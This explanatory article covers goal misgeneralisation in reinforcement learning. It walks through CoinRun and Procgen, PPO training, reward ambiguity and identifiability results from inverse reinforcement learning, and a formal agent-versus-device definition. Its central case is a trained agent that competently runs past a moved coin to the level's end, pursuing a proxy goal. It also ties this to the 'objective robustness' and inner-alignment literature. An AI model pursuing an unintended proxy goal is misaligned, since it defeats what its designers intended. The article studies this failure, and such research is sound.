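# Reward ambiguity and goal misgeneralisation in procedurally generated reinforcement learning environments

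## Reinforcement learning, generated levels and the CoinRun game

CoinRun is a simple platform game that OpenAI released in 2018 to measure how well game-playing agents handle levels they weren't trained on. The player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent until it reached the coin reliably, then put the coin somewhere else. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin had always meant reaching the right-hand end.

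### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines by five parts. These are a set of states, each being the full situation at one moment; a set of actions; a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each transition; and a probability distribution over starting states.

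The policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the work on CoinRun, it is a neural network that takes an image of the game as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. The image does not contain the full state, but this matters little here.

One play of a level, from start to finish, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted:

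G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Langosco and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a coin worth 10 adds about 9.5 to the return if the agent reaches it at step 50 and about 6.1 at step 500. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which in this game means reaching the coin reliably and quickly.

To find such a policy, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. The critic takes an image and outputs a single number, V(s), which estimates the future return, meaning the discounted reward still to come if the agent keeps playing as it does now. In the CoinRun agent, the actor and critic share most of one network and separate only near the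 output. Training then runs in a loop.

1. The actor plays. In the CoinRun experiments 256 copies of the game ran side by side for 256 steps each, which yields about 65,000 steps of experience per round.
2. The algorithm compares the critic's estimates with what followed. For each step it computes an error, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is positive when things went better than the critic had estimated. A weighted sum of this error and the ones after it gives the advantage of the action taken, Aₜ.
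3. The actor changes. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A). With ε at 0.2 there is nothing to gain from pushing ρ above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one, so a single lucky batch cannot overturn the policy.
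4. The critic changes too, so as to shrink the squared difference between its estimates and targets computed from the rewards that actually came. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying different actions, and the loop starts again with the new policy.

The clipping in step 3 is the method's main novelty. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

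Step 2 is important in CoinRun because the only reward comes at the very end. Suppose the critic's estimate is 6.0 before a jump and 7.0 after it. The jump earned no reward, but the error is 0.999 × 7.0 − 6.0, or roughly 0.99, so the jump becomes more probable. With the settings Langosco and colleagues used, the error at the moment of reaching the coin enters the advantage of an action 100 steps earlier with a weight of only about 0.005. Far from the coin, the actor therefore learns almost entirely from changes in the critic's estimates. The critic learns which images tend to come before a reward, using whatever features of those images predict it. The procedure never refers to the coin, which enters training only as coloured pixels and as the reward on the last step.

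The network's weights stop changing when training ends. At test time, researchers record the reward as a score but do not use it to update the agent, so an agent that runs past a coin is not corrected.

### Why the levels are generated

Procedural generation means that an algorithm, rather than a human designer, makes the content of a game. In CoinRun, a number called the seed fully determines each level, and a new seed gives a new layout.

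Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed CoinRun to address the problem of memorisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argued that the most common benchmarks of the time trained and tested agents on the same games, which made it impossible to tell a skill from a memorised sequence of moves. An earlier benchmark had divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set, but there were few levels and agents struggled to learn anything general from them. CoinRun avoided this shortage by generating levels from 2³² possible seeds.

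With that supply the team could vary the number of training levels and watch what happened. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unbounded stream in which practically every episode brought a new level (about two million in all). Each agent trained for 256 million steps and then played unseen levels with no further learning. The team ran everything five times, with two networks: a small one with three convolutional layers, and a deeper one known as IMPALA. These are some of the average scores, as the percentage of levels solved:

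| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. The gap between performance on training levels and new levels had almost disappeared by about 4,000 training levels for the deeper network, but was still visible at 16,000 for the small one. Standard remedies against memorisation, such as masking random patches of the image or penalising large weights, helped when only 500 training levels were available, but making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of them.

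A year later Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games with CoinRun as its first member. All 16 games use colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and a set of 15 actions, and each has an easy and a hard setting. To measure generalisation, Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy one, and then testing on the full range of levels. Across the suite, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they performed as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

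One experiment in the 2019 paper provides especially good evidence for using generated levels. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels instead of a fresh level every episode, moving on only after solving the current one, much as in older arcade benchmarks. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

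The agent that ran past the coin in 2022 had ample variety in its training levels by the standard of these results. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting.

### The rules of CoinRun

The player starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms in between. Touching a saw or an enemy or falling into a chasm kills the player. An episode ends when the player dies, collects the coin or runs out of time, which in the 2018 version happens after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward. In the version that Langosco and colleagues adapted, collecting it gives a reward of 10, with no penalty for dying and no reward for progress to the right.

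The generator always follows this plan, with the coin at the right-hand end, but varies much of the rest of the level. In the original game, it first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. In the Procgen version, it chooses the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles. It also picks the artwork and background.

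The two versions differ most in what the agent can see. Good play depends on knowing how fast the player is moving, which a single still image does not show. The original game therefore painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the image, one for horizontal and one for vertical velocity. The Procgen version leaves them out, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly more difficult, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the 2018 paper.

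The 2019 paper also measures how much reward is available without any skill, using a policy trained with the image blanked out. In CoinRun this policy scored about 5 out of 10. It cannot see the obstacles or the coin, and presumably it just runs and jumps to the right. An agent that knows only the direction can therefore get about half of the reward in the standard game.

### New levels and a changed generator

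Generalisation can mean two different things in this setting. A held-out test uses new seeds with the same generator, so the agent has not seen these particular levels, but they come from the same probability distribution as the training levels. All the scores in the table above come from tests of this kind. A test under distribution shift changes the generator itself, so that the agent faces a different distribution, with levels the original generator would never produce. Langosco and colleagues point out that their work differs from the Procgen papers in studying this second kind of generalisation, for which they modified the Procgen games.

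The modification was necessary because standard Procgen lets researchers control a level only by choosing its seed. Kirk and colleagues note that the only real decision left in such a benchmark is how many levels to train on. They consider testing on held-out seeds, after training on the rest of the range, a weak test that checks for little beyond memorising. Moving the coin requires rewriting the generator. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, when they replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm. They made the coin's horizontal position a setting and reserved separate seeds for evaluation, so their agents always played new levels at test and the researchers could decide independently whether to move the coin.

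A good held-out score may not carry over to levels where the coin has moved, because policies with different goals can score the same on levels from the original generator. For example, two policies may be equally good at running and jumping, but one heads for the coin and the other for the right-hand end of the level. On any level from the original generator, they do the same thing and earn the same return. They therefore have the same average return on training levels and on new ones, and so the same generalisation gap, a measure researchers often report, which is the training average minus the test average. This holds whether the training set has 200 levels, 100,000 or an unlimited supply, since the two policies behave the same way on every additional level. Once the generator puts coins in the middle of the level, the first policy stops to collect them and the second gets one only if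 it happens to be in the way.

An agent that solves 98 per cent of held-out levels has learned to handle saws and chasms in new arrangements. But the score is no evidence of which of the two policies the agent has learned, and its behaviour after the coin is moved depends on which one it learned.

Different changes to the game can cause different kinds of failure. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare the moved coin with a test that altered the image's contrast. Altering the contrast made the agent lose its skill at the game, whereas the agent that ran past the moved coin played as well as before.

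Kirk and colleagues explain that if two features of a game are rigidly linked throughout training, a policy cannot learn that they can vary independently. In CoinRun, the linked features are the position of the coin and the end of the level. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues built a variant without that link, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random across larger levels. It was much harder, and agents needed a form of memory and two billion steps of training. But the team trained separate agents for this variant and tested them on levels of the same kind, because they were studying memorisation, for which it did not matter that the coin in the simpler game was always on the right.

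## How several reward functions can fit the same behaviour

In standard CoinRun levels, an agent's behaviour fits two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Researchers first studied this kind of ambiguity from an observer's perspective. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a policy, or a record of behaviour, and infers a reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include among its uses studying animal behaviour and teaching machines tasks whose rewards are hard to write by hand.

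Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed three methods for this inference and named its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They also worked out which reward functions belong to the set. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state, so that R is a list with one number per state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

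(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities, P_π for following the policy and P_a for taking action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the expected return from each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that the policy's action leads, on average, to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to.

The observed behaviour never determines a unique reward function. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then earns the same and none is better than the observed one. The inequalities a reward must satisfy are also linear, so doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits, as does adding two such rewards.

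### A corridor with four reward functions

A simple example is a game set in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 1 or cell 5 ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A coin lies in one of the end cells.

The reward function "reach the coin" gives 1 for entering the coin's cell, and "reach cell 5" gives 1 for entering cell 5. When the coin is in cell 5, the best policy under both is to run right. The first step gives no reward and the second gives 1, so the discounted return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the coin is in cell 1, running right still has a return of 0.9 under "reach cell 5", but its return under "reach the coin" is 0.

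Two more reward functions ignore the coin altogether. One pays 1 for every step right. The other does the same but also charges 1 for every step left. These are the returns of three simple policies:

| Reward function | Run right | Run left | Shuttle between cells 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin (coin in cell 5) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the coin (coin in cell 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reach cell 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
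| 1 per step right | 1.9 | 0 | 5.3 |
| 1 per step right, −1 per step left | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0.5 |

Running right is not the best policy under a reward of 1 for each step right, even though that reward seems to describe an agent that runs right. An agent that shuttles between cells 3 and 4 collects 1 on every other step and never ends the episode, for a return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3. Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn, a practice known as reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to added rewards that lack a particular mathematical form.

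The penalty for steps to the left removes the loop, so running right is again the best policy from every inner cell. This reward function and "reach cell 5" now share a best policy, although its return is 1.9 under the first and 0.9 under the second. They also rank the inferior policies differently, since shuttling is better than running left under the first but not under the second. An observer who sees only the best policy cannot detect either difference.

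### Ambiguity that another environment can remove

Amin and Singh distinguish differences between reward functions that further observation of the agent could reveal from those that no observation could. They define an environment as everything in the decision problem except the reward, namely the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. Two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For example, measuring reward in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which policies are optimal.

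Representational ambiguity is the part of reward ambiguity that no experiment can remove. It consists mostly of the choice between behaviourally equivalent rewards, and Amin and Singh regard it as superficial, a matter of units. They also include the constant reward, which is not equivalent to the others but makes every policy optimal, so no observed behaviour can rule it out. They therefore define an inference method as successful if it recovers the reward, up to equivalence, whenever the true reward is not constant.

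Experimental ambiguity is the part of reward ambiguity that exists because the agent has faced too few environments. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a small reward at another square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Building walls in other places can distinguish these explanations. In one arrangement, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which lets an observer compare the sizes of the two rewards.

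The corridor contains the same kind of ambiguity. Moving the coin to cell 1 separates "reach the coin" from "reach cell 5". A trapdoor that takes the agent to cell 5 when it steps left from cell 3 would separate "reach cell 5" from the reward function that rewards steps right and penalises steps left. Under "reach cell 5", the trapdoor is better than running right because it gives 1 immediately instead of 0.9. Under the other reward function, running right is still better, with a return of 1.9 instead of −1.

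Amin and Singh prove that an observer who may design any transitions can find the rewards of d states to within an error ε, up to equivalence, using a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). Their procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to identify the best and worst states. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent gives the value of that state.

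Real observers have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the observer saw the agent in only one maze, they used a standard rule to pick one reward function among those that fit its behaviour. Even with the best combination of maze and settings they tried, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They got better estimates by observing the agent in a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

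### Changing a reward without changing the best policy

The simplest harmless change is to multiply the reward by a positive number α. This multiplies every return by α, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step is also harmless if episodes never end, because every policy's return then rises by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). If episodes can end, policies that last longer gain more. Adding 1 per step to "reach cell 5" gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for running right, but 10 for shuttling back and forth forever.

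Potential shaping allows much larger changes. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode, the sum of these extra terms is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + …,

in which everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), as long as Φ is zero in states that end the episode. Every policy therefore loses the same amount from a given starting state. Adding a constant is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere, and the need for a zero potential at the end explains why it goes wrong when episodes end.

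Ng and colleagues proved that potential shaping keeps the optimal policies the same. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, any change other than positive scaling and potential shaping may alter those policies. The "1 per step right" bonus is not a form of potential shaping.

A shaped reward can look nothing like the original. If the potential of each inner cell is its best return under "reach cell 5" (0.81 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4), the shaped reward is zero for every step right, including the step into cell 5. Steps left have a reward of −0.81 from cell 2, −0.171 from cell 3 and −0.19 from cell 4. An observer who saw these values might not guess that they have anything to do with reaching cell 5, yet the shaped reward ranks the policies in the corridor exactly as "reach cell 5" does.

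The guarantee depends on the discount factor. Suppose that Φ is −2 in cell 4 and 0 in the other cells. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 now gives a reward of −1.8, and the step from cell 4 to cell 5 gives 3. With the original discount factor of 0.9, running right from cell 3 is still worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only −1.8 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.3, so the agent does better by running left, which gives a reward of 0. Under the original reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would still run right.

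Other changes are safe only in the environment for which somebody has checked them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe two. One moves reward between the possible next states of an action so that the average stays the same, and it puts no restriction at all on the reward for transitions that cannot happen. They call this S′-redistribution. The other is the most general change that preserves the optimal policies in a given environment. It starts from any function Ψ, which serves as the new list of best returns, and requires

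E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a was an optimal action before the change. Each inferior action must fall short of Ψ(s), but may do so by any amount.

| Change to the reward | Where the optimal policies stay the same |
|---|---|
| Multiply by α > 0 | Every environment |
| Add a constant | Every environment in which play never ends |
| Potential shaping | Every environment with the same discount factor |
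| S′-redistribution | Only guaranteed with the same transition probabilities |
| General optimality-preserving change | Only guaranteed with the same transition probabilities and discount factor |
| Replace by a constant | Generally nowhere, since every policy becomes optimal if play never ends |

### Agents that choose with some randomness

A perfect agent's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions, and takes worse ones less often, also gives information about how much better one action is than another. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how much can be learned about the reward from an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness. At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly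 the agent spreads its choices.

The best policy for such an agent takes every action with some probability, given by

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the best attainable total from state s, with the bonus included, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent begins with action a. Q(s, a) is also the immediate reward f(s, a) plus the discounted average of V over the next states. Substituting this and rearranging gives

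f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

An observer who knows the policy, the transition probabilities, λ and γ knows everything on the right-hand side except V. Cao and colleagues proved that for every function from states to numbers, exactly one reward has that function as its V and produces the observed policy.

Counting confirms the result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n degrees of freedom remain in the reward. In the three inner cells of the corridor, the reward has six numbers and the policy has three independent ones.

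Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward no longer fits all behaviour. It leaves the agent only the bonus for randomness to maximise, which does not produce purposeful behaviour. But setting V to zero always gives a reward that fits, f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), under which the agent values each action for its own sake and has no reason to look ahead. From one policy, an observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent steps right because that step is rewarded or because it leads to a later reward.

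A second discount factor can separate these explanations. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward. An agent rewarded for reaching cell 5 then has no preference between left and right in cell 3, since neither step earns a reward, while an agent rewarded for the actions themselves behaves as before.

In their general argument, Cao and colleagues write the formula for f twice, once for each discount factor or set of transition probabilities, and subtract. The reward is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the two lists of values. If the two environments differ enough in how actions affect what comes next, the equations determine V up to a constant, and with it the reward. A known deadline can also make the reward identifiable within a single environment, because an agent has less future to consider as the deadline approaches. Under suitable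 conditions on which states the agent can reach and when, its changing behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

Whether a change of transitions can rule out a shaped reward depends on the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues define the reward by the current state and action, without reference to the next state. In the shaped version of "reach cell 5", stepping left from cell 3 gives a reward of −0.171. If the trapdoor now makes that step lead to cell 5, a reward defined by state and action is still −0.171, so it favours running right and an observer can rule it out. Under the shaping formula, however, the reward depends on where the agent lands. The step through the trapdoor gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the agent takes it, just as it would under the original reward. With rewards of this kind, no change of transitions can reveal potential shaping while the discount factor stays the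 same. Detecting the shaping is also unnecessary, because the agent behaves the same way with or without it in all these environments.

### Rewards that the data cannot separate

Skalse and Abate put these results into one framework. They treat a source of data as a function that maps each reward function to what the observer sees, such as the optimal policy. Two reward functions belong to the same class if the observer sees the same thing for both, so each reward function belongs to exactly one class. With unlimited data, an inference method can find the right class, but it cannot use the data to choose between the reward functions in that class.

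What a reward will be used for also divides reward functions into classes. For someone who wants to compute an optimal policy, rewards that lead to the same optimal policies are interchangeable. The data are good enough for a given use if any two rewards they cannot distinguish are equally acceptable for that use.

Skalse and Abate work out the classes for three common models of behaviour. If the observer sees all the optimal actions in every state, two rewards fall into the same class exactly when a general optimality-preserving change turns one into the other. The other two models are the entropy-regularised agent and the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their value when optimal actions follow. For both, the classes are smaller and contain only rewards that differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. For example, in cell 4 of the corridor,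 stepping left is worth 0.19 less than the optimal action under "reach cell 5", and 0.29 less under the reward that is positive for steps right and negative for steps left. An optimal agent never steps left under either reward, but a Boltzmann-rational agent steps left more often under "reach cell 5", so the observer can tell the two rewards apart.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the observer uses the inferred reward in the same environment, because every reward in one of the smaller classes ranks all policies in the same order. This guarantee does not carry over to a new environment. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently they rank policies in a given environment. Within each of the smaller classes, the distance is 0 in the environment where the observer collected the data. If the transition probabilities change,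 even in a single state, the largest distance within every class is 1. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

The trapdoor shows how such a small change can have such a bad result. In the original corridor, no agent can step from cell 3 straight into cell 5, so the observer has no evidence about the reward for that step. Rewards of +1,000 and −1,000 fit equally well, and once the trapdoor opens, the choice between them determines which policy is best. These worst cases show that no method can guarantee a good result from the data alone, though a method may still get one. They also depend on allowing the reward to vary with the next state. The favourable results assume unlimited data and an agent that behaves exactly as the model prescribes. Skalse and Abate find that the Boltzmann-rational model still ranks policies correctly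 if the observer is wrong about how random the agent is, but not if the model is wrong in any other way.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that discount the future by a factor that varies from step to step, as people often seem to do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) extends it to robustness when the data only partly determine the reward.

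The most important result for CoinRun is Skalse and colleagues' proof that records of play contain no information about the reward for transitions the agent can never reach from its starting states. This holds for demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent and for a person's judgements about which of two complete episodes is better. It holds even if the observer learns the exact return of every possible episode.

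The corridor fits this description if a state includes the positions of both the agent and the coin. When every episode starts with the coin in cell 5, the states with the coin in cell 1 are unreachable. "Reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" give the same reward on every transition that can occur, so watching a noisier agent or more episodes does not help tell them apart. One source of data in their catalogue avoids this problem. A person compares short fragments that may begin in any state, including unreachable ones with the coin in cell 1.

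### From observer to learner

A reinforcement learner receives the reward at every step, while the observers in these theorems have to infer it from behaviour. But the learner receives only numbers for the transitions it makes, not the rule that produced them. In the corridor with the coin in cell 5, each of the six transitions from the inner cells has the same reward under "reach the coin" as under "reach cell 5".

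Suppose two agents start with the same network and the same random numbers. One is rewarded for reaching the coin and the other for reaching cell 5, and the coin stays in cell 5 throughout training. They receive the same reward at every step, so every update is the same and they finish with identical weights. Their behaviour when the coin is in cell 1 therefore cannot depend on which reward function the designer wrote.

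Potential shaping affects a learner differently, because it does change the rewards the learner receives. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for learners that store an estimated value for each action, shaping the rewards leads to the same updates as keeping the original rewards and adding the potential to the initial estimates. "Reach the coin" and "reach cell 5" give identical rewards while the coin is in cell 5, so switching between them does not have even the effect of changing the initial estimates.

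One may object that the reward in CoinRun is not ambiguous, because the designer wrote a definite rule that rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is. On this view, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level has failed to generalise to unfamiliar images, as neural networks often do, and reward ambiguity is a problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that an agent trained on a specified reward does not have.

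The objection is partly right. The policy network may contain nothing that corresponds to a reward function, and we can say that several policies agree on the training levels without mentioning rewards. Skalse and colleagues themselves make a point about generalisation when they note that, if two environments have very different reachable states, the result depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. Every policy also maximises some reward function, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for the rest. Saying that an agent has learned a different reward function is therefore uninformative unless we restrict which reward functions count.

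With such a restriction, describing behaviour in terms of reward does add information. When the coin is in cell 1, a policy can go left or right in each of the three inner cells, so there are eight possible policies, and training in the corridor does not favour any of them. Starting from cell 3, two policies reach the coin, two reach cell 5, and the other four move back and forth between two cells forever. All six policies that miss the coin are errors of generalisation, but only the two that reach cell 5 are good at something. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained behaved like those two. "Reach the end of the level" predicts its behaviour, whereas "failed to generalise" would apply equally to an agent that jumped on the spot.

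Writing the reward more carefully does not solve this problem by itself. The reward rule in CoinRun was already correct, but no training level put the coin where the rule would have made a difference. Either training has to include such levels, or something other than the reward data has to favour the coin.

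## What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent that did well in training competently pursues a goal its designer did not intend in a new situation. This includes an agent that runs past the coin but not one that jumps on the spot, although both fail to collect it. "Competently" and "goal" are hard to define, and researchers have proposed at least four definitions that classify some agents differently.

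The idea predates the term "goal misgeneralisation". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) traces it to Paul Christiano's 2018 distinction between benign failures, in which an agent no longer behaves capably in a new situation, and malign failures, in which it behaves capably but pursues an unintended objective. Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* uses "objective robustness" for the property an agent lacks when its capabilities generalise but its objective does not. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) accordingly presents the early CoinRun results as "objective robustness failures".

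Langosco and colleagues switched to "goal misgeneralisation", a term that Rohin Shah had proposed, in their 2022 paper. They wanted to avoid confusion with errors in the reward function and having two names for the same thing. They also added a formal definition. David Krueger, who joined the project after the first preprint, had suggested basing it on an existing method for telling agents from devices.

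### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues call the designer's reward function R the intended objective. The behavioural objective R′ is the reward function the agent appears to optimise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the environment changes in some way and the agent gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise an R′ different from R.

To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One explanation is that an agent produced it, meaning a policy that pursues some reward function. The other is that a device produced it, meaning a policy that reacts to what it observes without optimising anything. Nobody knows in advance which goal or which device to consider, so each explanation is a weighted average, or mixture, over many candidates:

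p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over reward functions R,

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over devices d.

The prior weights η express how plausible each candidate is before anyone has seen the behaviour. The term p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that device d produces the trajectory τ. A popular choice for p_agt(τ | R) is a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), so each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. Another option is to train a learning algorithm on R and measure how often it produces τ.

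A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and, on average over its trajectories τ in the test environment, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). The goals R that best fit a trajectory are those with the highest p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), which is proportional to the probability of R given τ.

We can calculate this by hand for the corridor from the previous section. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 and the agent runs right from cell 3 to cell 5. The devices are the corridor's eight possible policies, weighted equally. Two of them go right in both cell 3 and cell 4, so p_dev is 2/8, or 0.25. Suppose also that the possible goals are "reach the coin" and "reach cell 5", with equal weights and perfect optimisation. Only "reach cell 5" produces this trajectory, so p_agt is 0.5. This is goal misgeneralisation because the agent explanation is better and the return under "reach the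 coin" is 0.

### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested their definition in a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four possible moves. They did not train any agents for this test. Instead they generated four types of trajectory by rule, from a fixed start, a fixed goal square and randomly drawn alternatives to both:

- In the in-distribution type, the path goes by the shortest route from a random start to the usual goal square.
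- In the goal misgeneralisation type, the intended goal moves to a random square, but the path still goes by the shortest route to the old one.
- In the capability failure type, the policy has memorised a single path from the usual start. From a random start it moves at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to cross the memorised path, which it then follows to the goal.
- In the robust type, the path goes by the shortest route to the goal, wherever it is.

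Each candidate goal was either to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the intended goal wherever it lay, and all the candidates had equal weight. The model of an agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the best action for its goal, and the result is averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The model of a device allows for random actions in the same way, but its only input is the type of square directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal).

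| Type of trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The scores are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. For the misgeneralising policy, the difference is 15.9, which makes the trajectory about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation. Once an observer guesses which square the policy is heading for, nearly every step is predictable, because every step brings the policy closer to that square. A device has no information about its position, so the device explanation cannot predict turns in the middle of an open area and has to treat them as random slips.

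The capability failure has no such pattern. Each random choice among four moves has a probability of 1/4, so 50 random moves give a score of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3. The device score of 69 is therefore about what random moves would give. The agent score is slightly worse because no square in the grid accounts for the direction of the walk.

The robust policy also counts as an agent, with scores close to those of the misgeneralising one. The mixtures only test for goal-directed behaviour, so the test reward is needed to tell whether the goal is the right one. The test for goal-directedness is also easy, because the researchers compared perfectly direct routes with aimless wandering. A trained network may fall in between, for example by heading for a goal and getting stuck on the way.

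The result depends on the prior over goals, which the researcher chooses, but this choice matters less as the observed behaviour gets longer. In the corridor, giving "reach cell 5" a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5 lowers p_agt to 0.1. This is below 0.25, so the same run to the right is now attributed to a device. But each additional cell halves the probability that a device runs right all the way, and after four steps it is 0.0625, which is less than the 0.1 given by the lower weight. In the gridworld, the weights would have to change by a factor of millions to change the classification of the misgeneralising policy.

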